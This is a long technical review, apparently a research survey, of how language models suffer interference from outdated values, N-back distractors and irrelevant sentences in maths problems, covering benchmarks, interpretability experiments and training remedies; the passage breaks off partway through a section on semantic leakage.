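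This is good evidence against length as the explanation, but the test doesn't vary the number of outdated values that compete with each answer. In the version with 125 updates, every tracked key has 124 old values, whether the model tracks two keys or 46. Tracking more keys increases the number of values the model has to find and report at once. Wang and Sun think both kinds of load use up a single limited capacity, similar to human working memory. Accuracy also fell steeply when they made the values longer, and every model scored below 40% once each value consisted of ten words joined together. A shared capacity would explain all of these results, but so would several separate difficulties that happen to produce similar curves.

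Guo and colleagues ran a more direct control, comparing prompts of the same length with and without overwriting. GPT-4o and two open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters made mistakes when 64 old values preceded the current one, but all three answered every matching prompt without overwritten values correctly. The overwriting itself must therefore have caused the errors.

A larger context window, which lets a model accept more text, did not help either. Wang and Sun scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve and sorted 30 models into four size classes. Size class predicted the score ($p = 0.006$), but context window length did not ($p = 0.89$). Together they explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, often performed like much smaller ordinary models.

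### Instructions to forget

People can usually follow an instruction to forget what they were told earlier. Wang and Sun tested whether models can too by inserting sentences such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, after most of the outdated values. At 100 updates per key, these instructions raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. When models made errors, they now tended to return a value from just before the instruction. When only half of the keys had an instruction, the errors for the other half did not cluster in this way.

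The instruction leaves the old values in the context and repeats the key close to some of them, which may make them easier for the model to find. Wang and Sun did not test this explanation, but Guo and colleagues report a similar effect. In their dialogues, a user changes a preference and later remarks that the old one no longer applies. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference in 14.8% of dialogues when this remark came long before the question, and in 36.7% when it came shortly before. Only the order of the messages differed. GPT-4o never answered with the old preference in either case.

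Other instructions did no better, including telling the model to pay close attention to the updates that followed or that a new session was starting. When asked to work out which part of the text mattered before answering, models correctly replied that the answer was near the end, but were no more likely to find it.

Wang and Sun did find one prompt that helped. About 120 updates before the end of the stream, they inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply from the model, and a new request to track the keys through the remaining updates. With this fake exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates per key as it was without it at 30 to 45. Post-training teaches chat models to treat a conversation as a series of turns, which may be why the fake exchange worked better than a sentence announcing a new session.

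The improvement was only partial. The last 120 updates include fewer than three per key, so if the model had ignored everything earlier, it should have been about as accurate as it was with three updates per key. The method is also not selective, because it reduces the influence of everything before the fake exchange, including values that are still current.

### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models streams of updates to 46 keys and asked for either the first or the last value of each key. Every model was better at recalling the first. With 50 values per key, the models got 96% of the first values right on average. With 300, they got 25% of the first values and 3% of the last.

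Like Wang and Sun, they summarise each model's performance as the area under its accuracy curve, here with a maximum of about 188. The average model scored 69.5 points lower for last values than for first ones, but models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for last, so it had nearly closed the gap. GPT-5 scored 186 and 99, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 186 and only 22. (Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.)

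The score of 22 for o1 looks suspicious. o4-mini has the same score, and it is almost exactly what a model would get if it answered everything correctly with 3 values per key and nothing correctly with 10 or more. Such a sudden collapse seems more likely to reflect a technical problem, such as a missing answer, than a build-up of interference. Wang and Sun had a problem of this sort, as their reasoning models reached the output limit at around 100 updates or fewer. Up to that point, the reasoning version was no better than the ordinary one in three of four comparisons. Neither study is therefore strong evidence that reasoning can't help.

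The two studies also disagree about size. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, the number of parameters explained 49% of the variation in scores for first values but only 6% for last values, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that remembering an early value depends on a model's capacity, while picking out the latest depends on how attention selects among competing values. However, some of their parameter counts are guesses. They list GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, with the same 1,760 billion parameters as the full GPT-4.1. Mistakes like this could hide a real effect of size on scores for last values, although they didn't hide the effect for first values.

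### How people compare

People usually show the opposite bias. When participants in comparable experiments learn pairs of items and then new partners for the same items, the new pairs tend to disrupt memory of the old ones more than the other way round. Chattaraj and Raj note that this depends on the set-up, and that long practice on the first pairs can reverse the bias.

They suggest that transformers favour early values because every later position can attend to an early token, which gives it more chances to influence the answer, but they did not check this by examining any model's attention. Guo and colleagues' results also count against a general bias towards the earliest value. When Qwen2.5-72B had 64 old values to choose from, 7 of its 11 errors were the most recent old value, and none was the first.

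Wang and Sun emphasise two other differences between people and the models, drawing on earlier psychological research for the human results. In people, interference tends to level off as outdated items accumulate, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling towards zero. Citing Oberauer and Vockenberg, Wang and Sun attribute the levelling off to people's ability to break the link between a cue and its old value before storing a new one. The second difference is directed forgetting, in which people suffer less interference from items after an experimenter tells them to forget those items. Wang and Sun tried to reproduce this effect by instructing the models to forget.

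Comparing the scores themselves is harder. *PI-LLM Bench*, the public version of Wang and Sun's test, puts human accuracy above 99%, but their paper reports no human trials. That figure is plausible for someone who has the stream on paper and can look for each key from the end backwards, but not for someone relying on memory, who would need five hours just to hear 18,400 pairs at one per second. The plateau and directed forgetting both come from memory experiments. A model, like the reader with the paper, has the whole text available, but it has no equivalent of searching backwards line by line unless it writes out its reasoning. The psychological results are therefore a better guide to how interference should grow than to what score a model should reach.

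### Why outdated values win

Guo and colleagues found that models can answer with an old value even when they still encode the current one. They built 1,200 dialogues in which users change their preferences about meals, music or ways of learning, then trained linear probes on the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In dialogues where the models answered with an old value, the probes still gave the current value an average probability of 85% and 82%, respectively. Probes trained with shuffled labels gave it only 3% to 6%.

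Guo and colleagues attribute this to what they call attention drift, in which attention gives greater priority to old values than to the current one. A simple model with one attention layer illustrates how old values can win even when each is individually weaker. Suppose that a head gives the current value a score of $s_c$ and each of $k$ old values a score of $s_o$, and that the model copies a value with a probability equal to the attention it receives. The probability of the correct answer is then

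$$P = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k e^{s_o}} = \frac{1}{1 + k e^{-(s_c - s_o)}}.$$

In the sentence about Mia, "Rome" had a score of 4 and "Paris" a score of 2. With one old city, "Rome" gets 88% of the attention shared among the cities. With eight old cities it gets 48%, with 64 it gets 10%, and with 256 it gets 3%, although its score hasn't changed. "Rome" would keep a constant share only if its lead over the old cities grew by about 0.69 each time their number doubled.

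This probability follows an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle when plotted against the logarithm of $k$, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. The resemblance is only suggestive, because a real model has many heads and can learn to score later values higher. But it offers a reason why people might reach a plateau and transformers might not, since $k$ stops growing if people discard an old value as they learn a new one.

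The evidence that attention causes the errors is strongest in Pythia-160M, a model small enough for Guo and colleagues to test every attention head. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of the errors on new examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was about one point and could have been due to chance.

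Attention routing, the proposed remedy, changes the attention scores directly while the model runs. In selected heads, it adds $\beta$ to the scores of the current value's tokens and subtracts $\beta$ from those of the old values, which multiplies the odds in favour of the current value by $e^{2\beta}$. In the example with 64 old cities, setting $\beta$ to 2 would raise the share for "Rome" from 10% to 86%. A version that adjusted $\beta$ to each input was tested on five small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

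Their accuracy rose from 5–47% to 81–95%, and they kept at least 98% of their previously correct answers. A fixed $\beta$ worked less well and hardly helped Qwen2.5-14B.

Routing has limited practical use because a separate program must first work out which value is current, and that program could simply add the value to the prompt as a reminder. The reminder worked better than routing in the Qwen and Mistral models but worse in Llama and Gemma. Routing also leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't teach the model anything. The experiment is more useful as evidence that attention controls which value the model gives. *Learning to Forget* (2026) instead proposes a memory process modelled on sleep to address the same problem.

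A model may mark a value as current when it reads an update but still fail to recall it later. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key of the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

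### Conversations and newer models

Interference also affects tasks that look more like ordinary use. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 dialogues that test whether a model can disregard interfering information and keep what is useful. Models did well without interference but struggled when it was present. Models with better memory in the interference-free dialogues were not reliably better at forgetting when there was information to disregard. The effect of longer contexts varied by scenario.

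The question format can hide this kind of error. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the ICF-Bench dialogues about changing preferences, with both free answers and multiple choice. Accuracy was nearly the same, but an old preference accounted for 82% of the errors in free answers and only 29% in multiple choice, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

OpenAI's MRCR test (multi-round co-reference resolution) combines interference with search by placing up to eight similar items in a long conversation and asking the model for a particular one. *PI-LLM Bench* presents Wang and Sun's task as the core difficulty of MRCR with the surrounding text removed, and lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that fail the task.

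However, whether GPT-5 fails depends on how much it has to report. Guo and colleagues gave several models 36 scenarios in which a single target, such as the room for a meeting, had 256 values before the current one.

| Model and type of answer | Current value | Old value | Correct without overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 3 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
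| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 4 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Wang and Sun's finding that accuracy falls towards zero no longer holds when models are asked for one value at a time, at least up to this load. Their conclusion that reasoning doesn't help also looks doubtful, though a single sentence of reasoning did almost nothing for GPT-4o. The comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other improvements in the newer models. The newer models may have learned to pay less attention to outdated values, or they may write out a search for the latest one, which would avoid the problem without making them better at forgetting.

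Reporting 46 values at once is still a harder test. GPT-5 scored just over half the maximum on Chattaraj and Raj's version, but Claude Opus 4.5's high score suggests that this limit isn't fixed either. Overwritten values cause errors beyond any effect of length, and this is the finding that has held up best.

Newer models still fail on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move items among 16 slots, as in a warehouse, and asked what a given slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another 9 of its responses were cut off at the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final contents of every slot.

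Interference does not fully explain these failures. The log never states the final contents, so the model has to calculate them through a long chain of moves, and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the problem of updates. Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 logs right when operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, and 16 right when the log stated each effect where it happened.

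Models did much better on planning tasks. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 had to book venues or schedule sessions after a series of changed and withdrawn requirements. Given the full history, they chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were incomplete or in the wrong format, and none was a readable plan based on an outdated requirement.

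## Why models misread the right item in a letter-matching task

Long streams of updates show that old values cause errors, but they are awkward material for finding out what goes wrong inside the network. The N-back task needs only about 24 letters. Psychologists use it to test working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available while a person works with it. A participant sees one letter at a time and reports whether it matches the target, which is the letter N positions earlier. A short 2-back sequence might run as follows:

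| Position | Letter | Target (two back) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | none | no match |
| 2 | k | none | no match |
| 3 | t | b | no match |
| 4 | k | k | match |
| 5 | r | t | no match |
| 6 | r | k | no match (lure: "r" is one back) |
| 7 | k | r | no match (lure: "k" is three back) |

Each letter matters only once more, N steps after it appears, and is a distractor at all other steps. A lure is a letter that repeats a recent one at a distance other than N. People do worse as N grows, and they report false matches most often on lures.

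Accuracy is a poor measure here. In a common version of the task only 8 of the 24 letters are matches, so someone who always answers "no match" is right two-thirds of the time. Researchers therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d′ (d-prime),

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of true matches that the participant reports (the hit rate), $F$ is the share of non-matches that the participant wrongly reports as matches (the false-alarm rate), and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With 81% hits and 23% false alarms, d′ is 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62. Guessing gives 0, however often the guesser says "match".

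A language model has all 24 letters in its context, so it's unclear why it should do worse as N grows. It may have misunderstood the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had models name the earlier letter before judging the match, which shows which letter they retrieved. Given 2-back instructions and a worked example, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time and almost always named the letter one back instead. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but had drifted to 1-back by about halfway through. Its own mistakes seem to have contributed to the drift, because planting 1-back answers in its history made further ones more likely. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back.

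### Two explanations for the same error

There are two accounts of why lures cause errors in models that do follow the instructions. On the precision account, attention lands on the wrong letter. If the model can't sharply distinguish adjacent positions, softmax gives the target's neighbours some of the attention weight. At position 7 in the table, the model would attend partly to the "k" three back and report a match.

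This account comes from Gong and Zhang's *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024). They trained very small transformers on N-back. In models with a single attention head, attention spread over more positions as N grew, and accuracy fell.

According to the interference account, attention finds the right letter, but the vector the model uses to decide also contains traces of other recent letters, which corrupt the answer. At position 7, the model would retrieve the "r" correctly but still report a match because of the remaining trace of the "k".

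*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested the two accounts against each other in 15 pretrained Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence with four lures. The prompt also supplied the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model couldn't build on its own mistakes. Gong also checked whether the models had misunderstood the task by finding the rule that best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule used the wrong distance in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more.

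Median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Larger models did better mainly when the task was easy, and d′ for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the typical model reported a match on 79% of lures next to the target position, but on only 4% of other non-matches.

### Where attention goes when a model errs

Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that affect the model's answer. This involves running the model on two sequences that are identical except for the target letter, so that one is a match and the other is not, and copying one head's output from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the head matters. At N = 2, patching the most important head alone recovered between 16% and 73% of the difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

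Gong then took each model's five most important heads and counted them as locating the target if its line in the prompt received at least as much attention as the line before or after it. The heads located the target on about 90% of the matches that models reported correctly. On misses, meaning true matches that a model fails to report, attention was off target in a median of only 16% of cases at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. So in most misses, the heads had located the right letter. In roughly half of all misses, the heads' combined output already favored the wrong answer. In about a third, it favored the right answer, but later layers lost it.

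In some cases, attention was off target more often than the medians suggest. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3, and in Qwen2.5-7B on 45% at N = 3. The claim that attention is usually in the right place therefore fits the largest model poorly. This may be because bigger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five no longer represent the whole computation. The criterion is also lenient, since it compares the target only with its two neighbours and would count a head as on target even if most of its attention went to another part of the prompt.

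On 91–96% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a line next to the target, usually the lure's, received more attention than the target did. This seems to support the precision account, but the heads may instead be searching by content. On non-matches that models answered correctly, the heads located the target only about a quarter of the time, which suggests that they attend to wherever the current letter appeared before. That is the target on a match and the lure on a lure trial. If so, the error lies in treating the repetition as a match without checking the distance, rather than in imprecise attention.

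This matters because lures are the models' main weakness. The models missed only about a fifth of true matches at N = 2 and 3, but labeled most of the adjacent lures at N = 2 as matches. "Attention finds the right item" fairly describes the misses. The more typical error is better described as attention finding a real repetition and the model not using the information about where it was.

That information does exist inside the models. Gong trained linear probes on the residual stream to tell matches from lures, and scored both the probes and the models' own answers by how often a random match gets a higher score than a random lure. Chance is 0.5. The models' answers scored a median of 0.63 at N = 2 and 0.58 at N = 3, while the best probes scored 1.00 and 0.98. When a model mistook a lure for a match, the probe still identified it as a lure in 95% of cases at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3. The signal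 was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

Guo and colleagues' probes similarly showed that models that answered with an overwritten value still encoded the current one. But a probe learns from thousands of labelled examples which feature of the activations separates "two back" from "one back" or "three back", whereas the model has to identify the right feature from an instruction and three solved sequences. The model may therefore have computed the distance without inferring that its answer should depend on it, which would be a subtler version of the misunderstanding that Hu and Lewis found.

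### Removing the other letters

To find out what causes the errors, Gong changed the models' activations while they performed the task at N = 2, 3 and 4, leaving out two cases in which a model was already close to chance. The first test sharpened attention by dividing a head's attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. At a temperature of 0.67, the sevenfold lead of "Rome" over "Paris" in the sentence about Mia would become about twentyfold. Sharpening the top three heads this way raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Flattening them with a temperature of 2 lowered it by 0.32, so the heads do affect performance but were already about as sharp as they should be.

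The second test removed competing content. Averaging a model's activations for each of the 20 letters in the task, and subtracting the overall mean, gives 19 directions that encode which letter is which. For each answer, Gong halved every earlier letter's component along these directions, except the target's. This blurs the identity of the distractors but leaves their positions intact. It raised d′ in 42 of 43 cases, by a median of 0.60. Across the models at N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed. ("Half" understates the edit, which acts again at every layer and so keeps halving whatever remains.)

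Two controls show that the letters themselves were responsible. Removing 19 random directions barely changed d′ (median change −0.03), and removing the target's letter instead of the distractors' lowered it by 1.54.

The benefit tended to grow with model size. In Qwen2.5-14B, blurring the distractors raised d′ from 2.42 to 2.88 at N = 2, from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3 and from 1.29 to 2.05 at N = 4. The model did better at 3-back with blurring than at 2-back without it. But disabling the ten most important heads hurt performance less in larger models. For these models, the evidence for interference comes mostly from the removal experiment, since the heads whose attention Gong measured contribute less to the answer.

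A simple formula shows why the two interventions could differ so much. Suppose that the model decides by adding up evidence for a match, and that this evidence has three parts: a true signal, leftover content from distractors, and unrelated noise. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the distractor content is gone, then

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

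Here $S$ is how far the true signal separates matches from non-matches on average, and $\beta$ is how much the distractors change that separation. Lures make $\beta$ negative because they push non-matches towards "match". The variances $\sigma_D^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ measure how much the distractors and the noise vary from trial to trial.

With $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$ and both variances equal to 1, d′ is $2/\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Removing half of the distractor content raises it to 2.24, because the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks. Sharpening a head can only remove the distractor content that comes through that head. If this is 5% of the total, d′ rises only to 1.49. Many heads in many layers write letters into the residual stream, so sharpening three of them perfectly leaves most of the distractor content in place.

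The formula models the decision, and Gong did not derive it from any network's weights. It wrongly predicts that removing all the distractor content works best. Complete removal raised d′ by a median of 0.46, but removal at half strength raised it more.

The comparison between the interventions, 0.60 against 0.05, is also uneven. Blurring every letter except the target requires knowing which letter is the target, which is most of the task. Sharpening doesn't use that knowledge, and on a lure trial it can focus attention even more strongly on the lure. Blurring the lure would also prevent a false alarm if attention had landed there by mistake, which is the precision account's explanation. The gain from blurring therefore proves that the distractors' letters cause the errors, but not how. Gong presents the blurring only as a causal test, and nobody could use it as a remedy without a separate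 way to find the target.

### Overlapping representations and general ability

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already argued that items in a model's working memory interfere with one another. They found that a diverse set of pretrained models encode several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly, rather than simply copying the relevant item from the context. Errors were biased towards recent items and depended on the statistics of the stimuli, as they do in people. Suppressing information about the stimuli improved performance.

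The size of that improvement is less certain. When Gong repeated their intervention, which removes a single direction at the positions where the model answers, d′ rose by a median of 0.11. This edit does not seem to single out the target, so 0.11 may be a better guide than 0.60 to what a model could gain without being told where the target is. Xiong and colleagues also found that the weakest models benefited most, whereas Gong found that the larger ones did.

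If suppressing irrelevant items were a general skill, models that are good at it should be good at other tasks too. Xiong and colleagues found that models with stronger working memory scored higher on standard benchmarks. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated lists of digits almost perfectly but did very badly at reciting them in reverse. Their scores on the reversed lists also correlated with their scores on two tests of abstract reasoning, Raven's Progressive Matrices and ARC-AGI-1. But newer and larger models tend to be better at most tasks, so neither correlation shows that one ability supports the other.

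de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found no such link. Their six open models matched or exceeded people on most working-memory tests, but those with more memory capacity were not better at ignoring distracting symbols or at adapting to new rules. With only six models, they could easily have missed a real relationship. Their results on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task are more telling. In this task, a participant works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People typically get 70–80% right, and every model scored well below that, although some prompts explicitly told the models to ignore all but the most recent messages. The task resembles the problem of overwritten values, with an outdated rule in place of an outdated fact.

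### Whether the limit is architectural

Gong and Zhang concluded that the capacity limit exists "in the nature of transformer models", much as Wang and Sun call the failure on overwritten values a fundamental constraint. But Gong and Zhang's own data gave reason to doubt this, since most of their models with more layers or heads exceeded 95% accuracy at every N and declined only slightly. Later experiments with transformers trained from scratch show fairly clearly where the limit comes from.

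A single attention layer, with nothing before or after it, can't compare two letters directly. Suppose a head always gives half its attention to the current letter and half to the target, and the model scores the result with a linear function. The score is then $f(\text{current}) + f(\text{target})$. The two matches "k, k" and "r, r" have a total score of $2f(k) + 2f(r)$, and so do the two mismatches "k, r" and "r, k", so no choice of $f$ can score both matches above both mismatches. Gong confirmed this by imposing such fixed attention on 720 trained one-layer models, and d′ dropped to almost exactly zero.

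One-layer models can detect a match only by shifting their attention when the letters agree, a clumsy method. Average sensitivity (d′) across 300 such models fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. Even for these models, the precision account fit the results only moderately well, because models that separated adjacent positions more sharply were no better at the task.

Two layers remove the problem. A head in the first layer copies the letter from N positions back into the current position, where the second layer compares it with the current letter. With learned position codes, Gong's two-layer models had a d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6, which means almost no errors. A single model that received a cue for N handled all six distances equally well. Xiong and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer that solved their tasks perfectly. The design needs a suitable way of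 representing position. Models with ALiBi, a scheme that always favours nearer positions, failed at every N because a head can't use it to pick out one specific distance.

The pretrained models that Gong tested have between 6 and 48 layers, which is deep enough for the task, but their training didn't sufficiently reward the right computation. In Pythia, performance on 2-back rose from chance to near its final level between training steps 1,000 and 8,000, and the rest of pretraining added little. A plausible reason is that attending to earlier occurrences of the current word often helps to predict what comes next, whereas it rarely matters whether the word appeared exactly two positions ago. Pretraining would then favour searching by content and leave the ability to check distance undeveloped.

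*Learning to Forget* argues for changing the architecture on the grounds that standard attention cannot suppress outdated entries, because all entries compete in the same softmax. It adds a learned gate that lowers the outdated entries' scores. The gated model recalled 99.5% of current values at an interference depth of 5, while an ordinary one recalled 8% at a depth of 1. But at that depth, picking at random between the old value and the current one would give 50%, so the ordinary model had probably not learned the task. A transformer can also learn to lower the scores of outdated entries through its queries and keys, as the two-layer models do for letters at the wrong distance. A gate doesn't guarantee success either. Gong trained a selective state-space model, a recurrent design that gates its memory according to the input, and its d′ still fell from 8.2 to 2.9 as N grew.

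Results from newer models suggest that the limit isn't fixed in practice either. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models ten memory tasks, including 1-, 2- and 3-back and one in which people keep moving to new cities. All the models were close to perfect, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 down to Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than the largest model Gong studied. Ordinary instruction tuning alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models Gong tested, with up to 7 billion parameters, got worse as N increased, just as the others did. The newer models might also struggle at larger N.

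### What training on one task can teach

The two-layer result is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach models to forget, because it shows that a transformer can learn to keep distractors out of its answer when training penalises every failure to do so. But the skill is narrow. The network only had to handle 20 consonants, and it could find the relevant letter by counting back a fixed number of positions. A fixed count doesn't work for a changed address, where the model has to understand that one sentence replaces another. The mechanism may not count as suppression either, since copying one letter and comparing it with another avoids the distractors without removing them.

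Practice within the task also helps large models. Before testing Llama 3.1 70B on 10-back, Hu and Lewis put solved examples of 1-back through 9-back in the prompt, in order. The share of letters it retrieved correctly rose from 57% to 72%. But examples may not help with other tasks. To make GPT-5.4 imitate the limits of human memory, Wang and colleagues showed it the complete answers of five people. Answers from the same task made its performance more human-like, but answers from a different working-memory task made almost no difference.

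That experiment changed only the prompt, and training the weights might generalize better. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a pretrained model on N-back with some letters and distances, then try it on new symbols, larger N, and overwritten values. Gong did not fine-tune any of the pretrained models, so it is unknown whether one that learned to resist lures would also stop answering with an old address.

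## Irrelevant sentences in maths problems, and training with distractors

For irrelevant sentences in school maths, researchers have run the kind of experiment that is missing for N-back. They train a model on problems with distractors, then test it on less familiar ones. A problem of this sort might read:

> Lena buys 4 boxes of pencils with 6 pencils in each, and gives 5 pencils away. Her brother is 9 years old. How many pencils does she have left?

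The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. A distracted model might also subtract the brother's age and answer 10. Using the number from the irrelevant sentence was a common mistake on GSM-IC, a benchmark that Freda Shi and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). On problems with more than two steps, some kinds of extra sentence cut the score of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, to zero, where a problem counts only if the model solves every variant of it. Models did better when the worked examples in the prompt also contained distractors. GSM-NoOp, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), adds statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer.

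GSM-IC has since become easy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models stayed highly accurate on it even when they reasoned at length. This may be partly because a sentence about a brother's age looks out of place. *DAGGER* (2026) criticises randomly added sentences for this reason, and instead uses distractors that give figures for the same kind of object as the problem. In Lena's problem, a distractor of this kind could say that her brother has 9 pencils.

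### Counting the distractors

GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it can't show how errors grow with the number of distractors. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called GSM-DC to measure this. A program first generates each problem as a graph, where each node is a quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. Because the graph has no loops, the program can order the quantities so that each depends only on earlier ones, then list the calculations that lead to the answer.

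The program then adds a chosen number of distractor nodes. Arrows can run from the solution to a distractor but never the other way, so the correct calculation stays the same. The program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences, then shuffles them. In one two-step problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The easy version adds one irrelevant sentence to these two sentences, and the hard version adds 14.

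Because the program has the solution, it can check every step of a model's working. Path accuracy is the share of problems in which the working includes all the necessary quantities and no irrelevant ones. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy was low even with one distractor, partly because the scoring was strict and the problems used arithmetic modulo 5 (so 3 + 4 = 2), which is unusual. In one example, GPT-4o mini avoided every irrelevant quantity but failed on step accuracy because it calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4.

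They describe the growth of the error rate $E$ with the number of distractors $m$ as roughly a power law,

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ rises with the length of the solution. For Grok-3-Beta they give 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The second exponent is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. With $\delta = 0.49$, going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but Grok's error rate on five-step problems went from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The qualitative finding is safer: more distractors cause more errors, and longer problems suffer more.

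### Weak and strong distractors in training

To see whether training helps, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems, then tested each version on new problems of the same length and on longer ones. The table gives step accuracy in per cent.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, distractors | Up to 15 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, clean |
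|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distractor problems of familiar length, without reducing accuracy on clean ones. It also reduced arithmetic errors. In solutions where it had chosen the right quantities, the version trained on clean problems made a calculation error about 13% of the time, compared with 2% for the version trained on the mixture.

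The benefit was small on longer problems and shrank quickly as the number of steps increased. On 16-step problems with distractors, the mixed version solved 33% and the clean version 22%. On 19-step problems, the figures were 15% and 14%.

Training with few distractors seems to have done harm, since that version did worse than the one trained without distractors on everything except distractor problems of familiar length. But the "few" setting adds no distractors to problems of 11 or more steps, so both versions were trained on long problems without distractors. The "few" version still solved less than half as many long problems of this kind. Distractors don't easily explain that gap, which may reflect chance differences between training runs.

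Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, because "many" beat "mixed". But the mixture varied only the number of distractors, which all came from the same templates. The experiment therefore tests whether the skill carries over to longer problems, but not to new kinds of distractor.

A second model that scored partial solutions also helped. At each step, the solver generated several continuations and kept the highest-scoring ones. This raised accuracy on long distractor problems from 18.6% to 24.2% for the version trained with many distractors.

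### Liking yellow and driving a school bus

An irrelevant detail can also influence a model's answer when the prompt has no correct answer. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". The researchers measured this effect, called semantic leakage, with 109 prompts, each paired with a control that leaves out the detail ("He works as a").

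They asked which of the two completions was closer in meaning to the detail, here "yellow". The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the completion that followed the detail is closer, counting ties as half. Without leakage, either completion is equally likely to be closer, so the expected rate is 50%.

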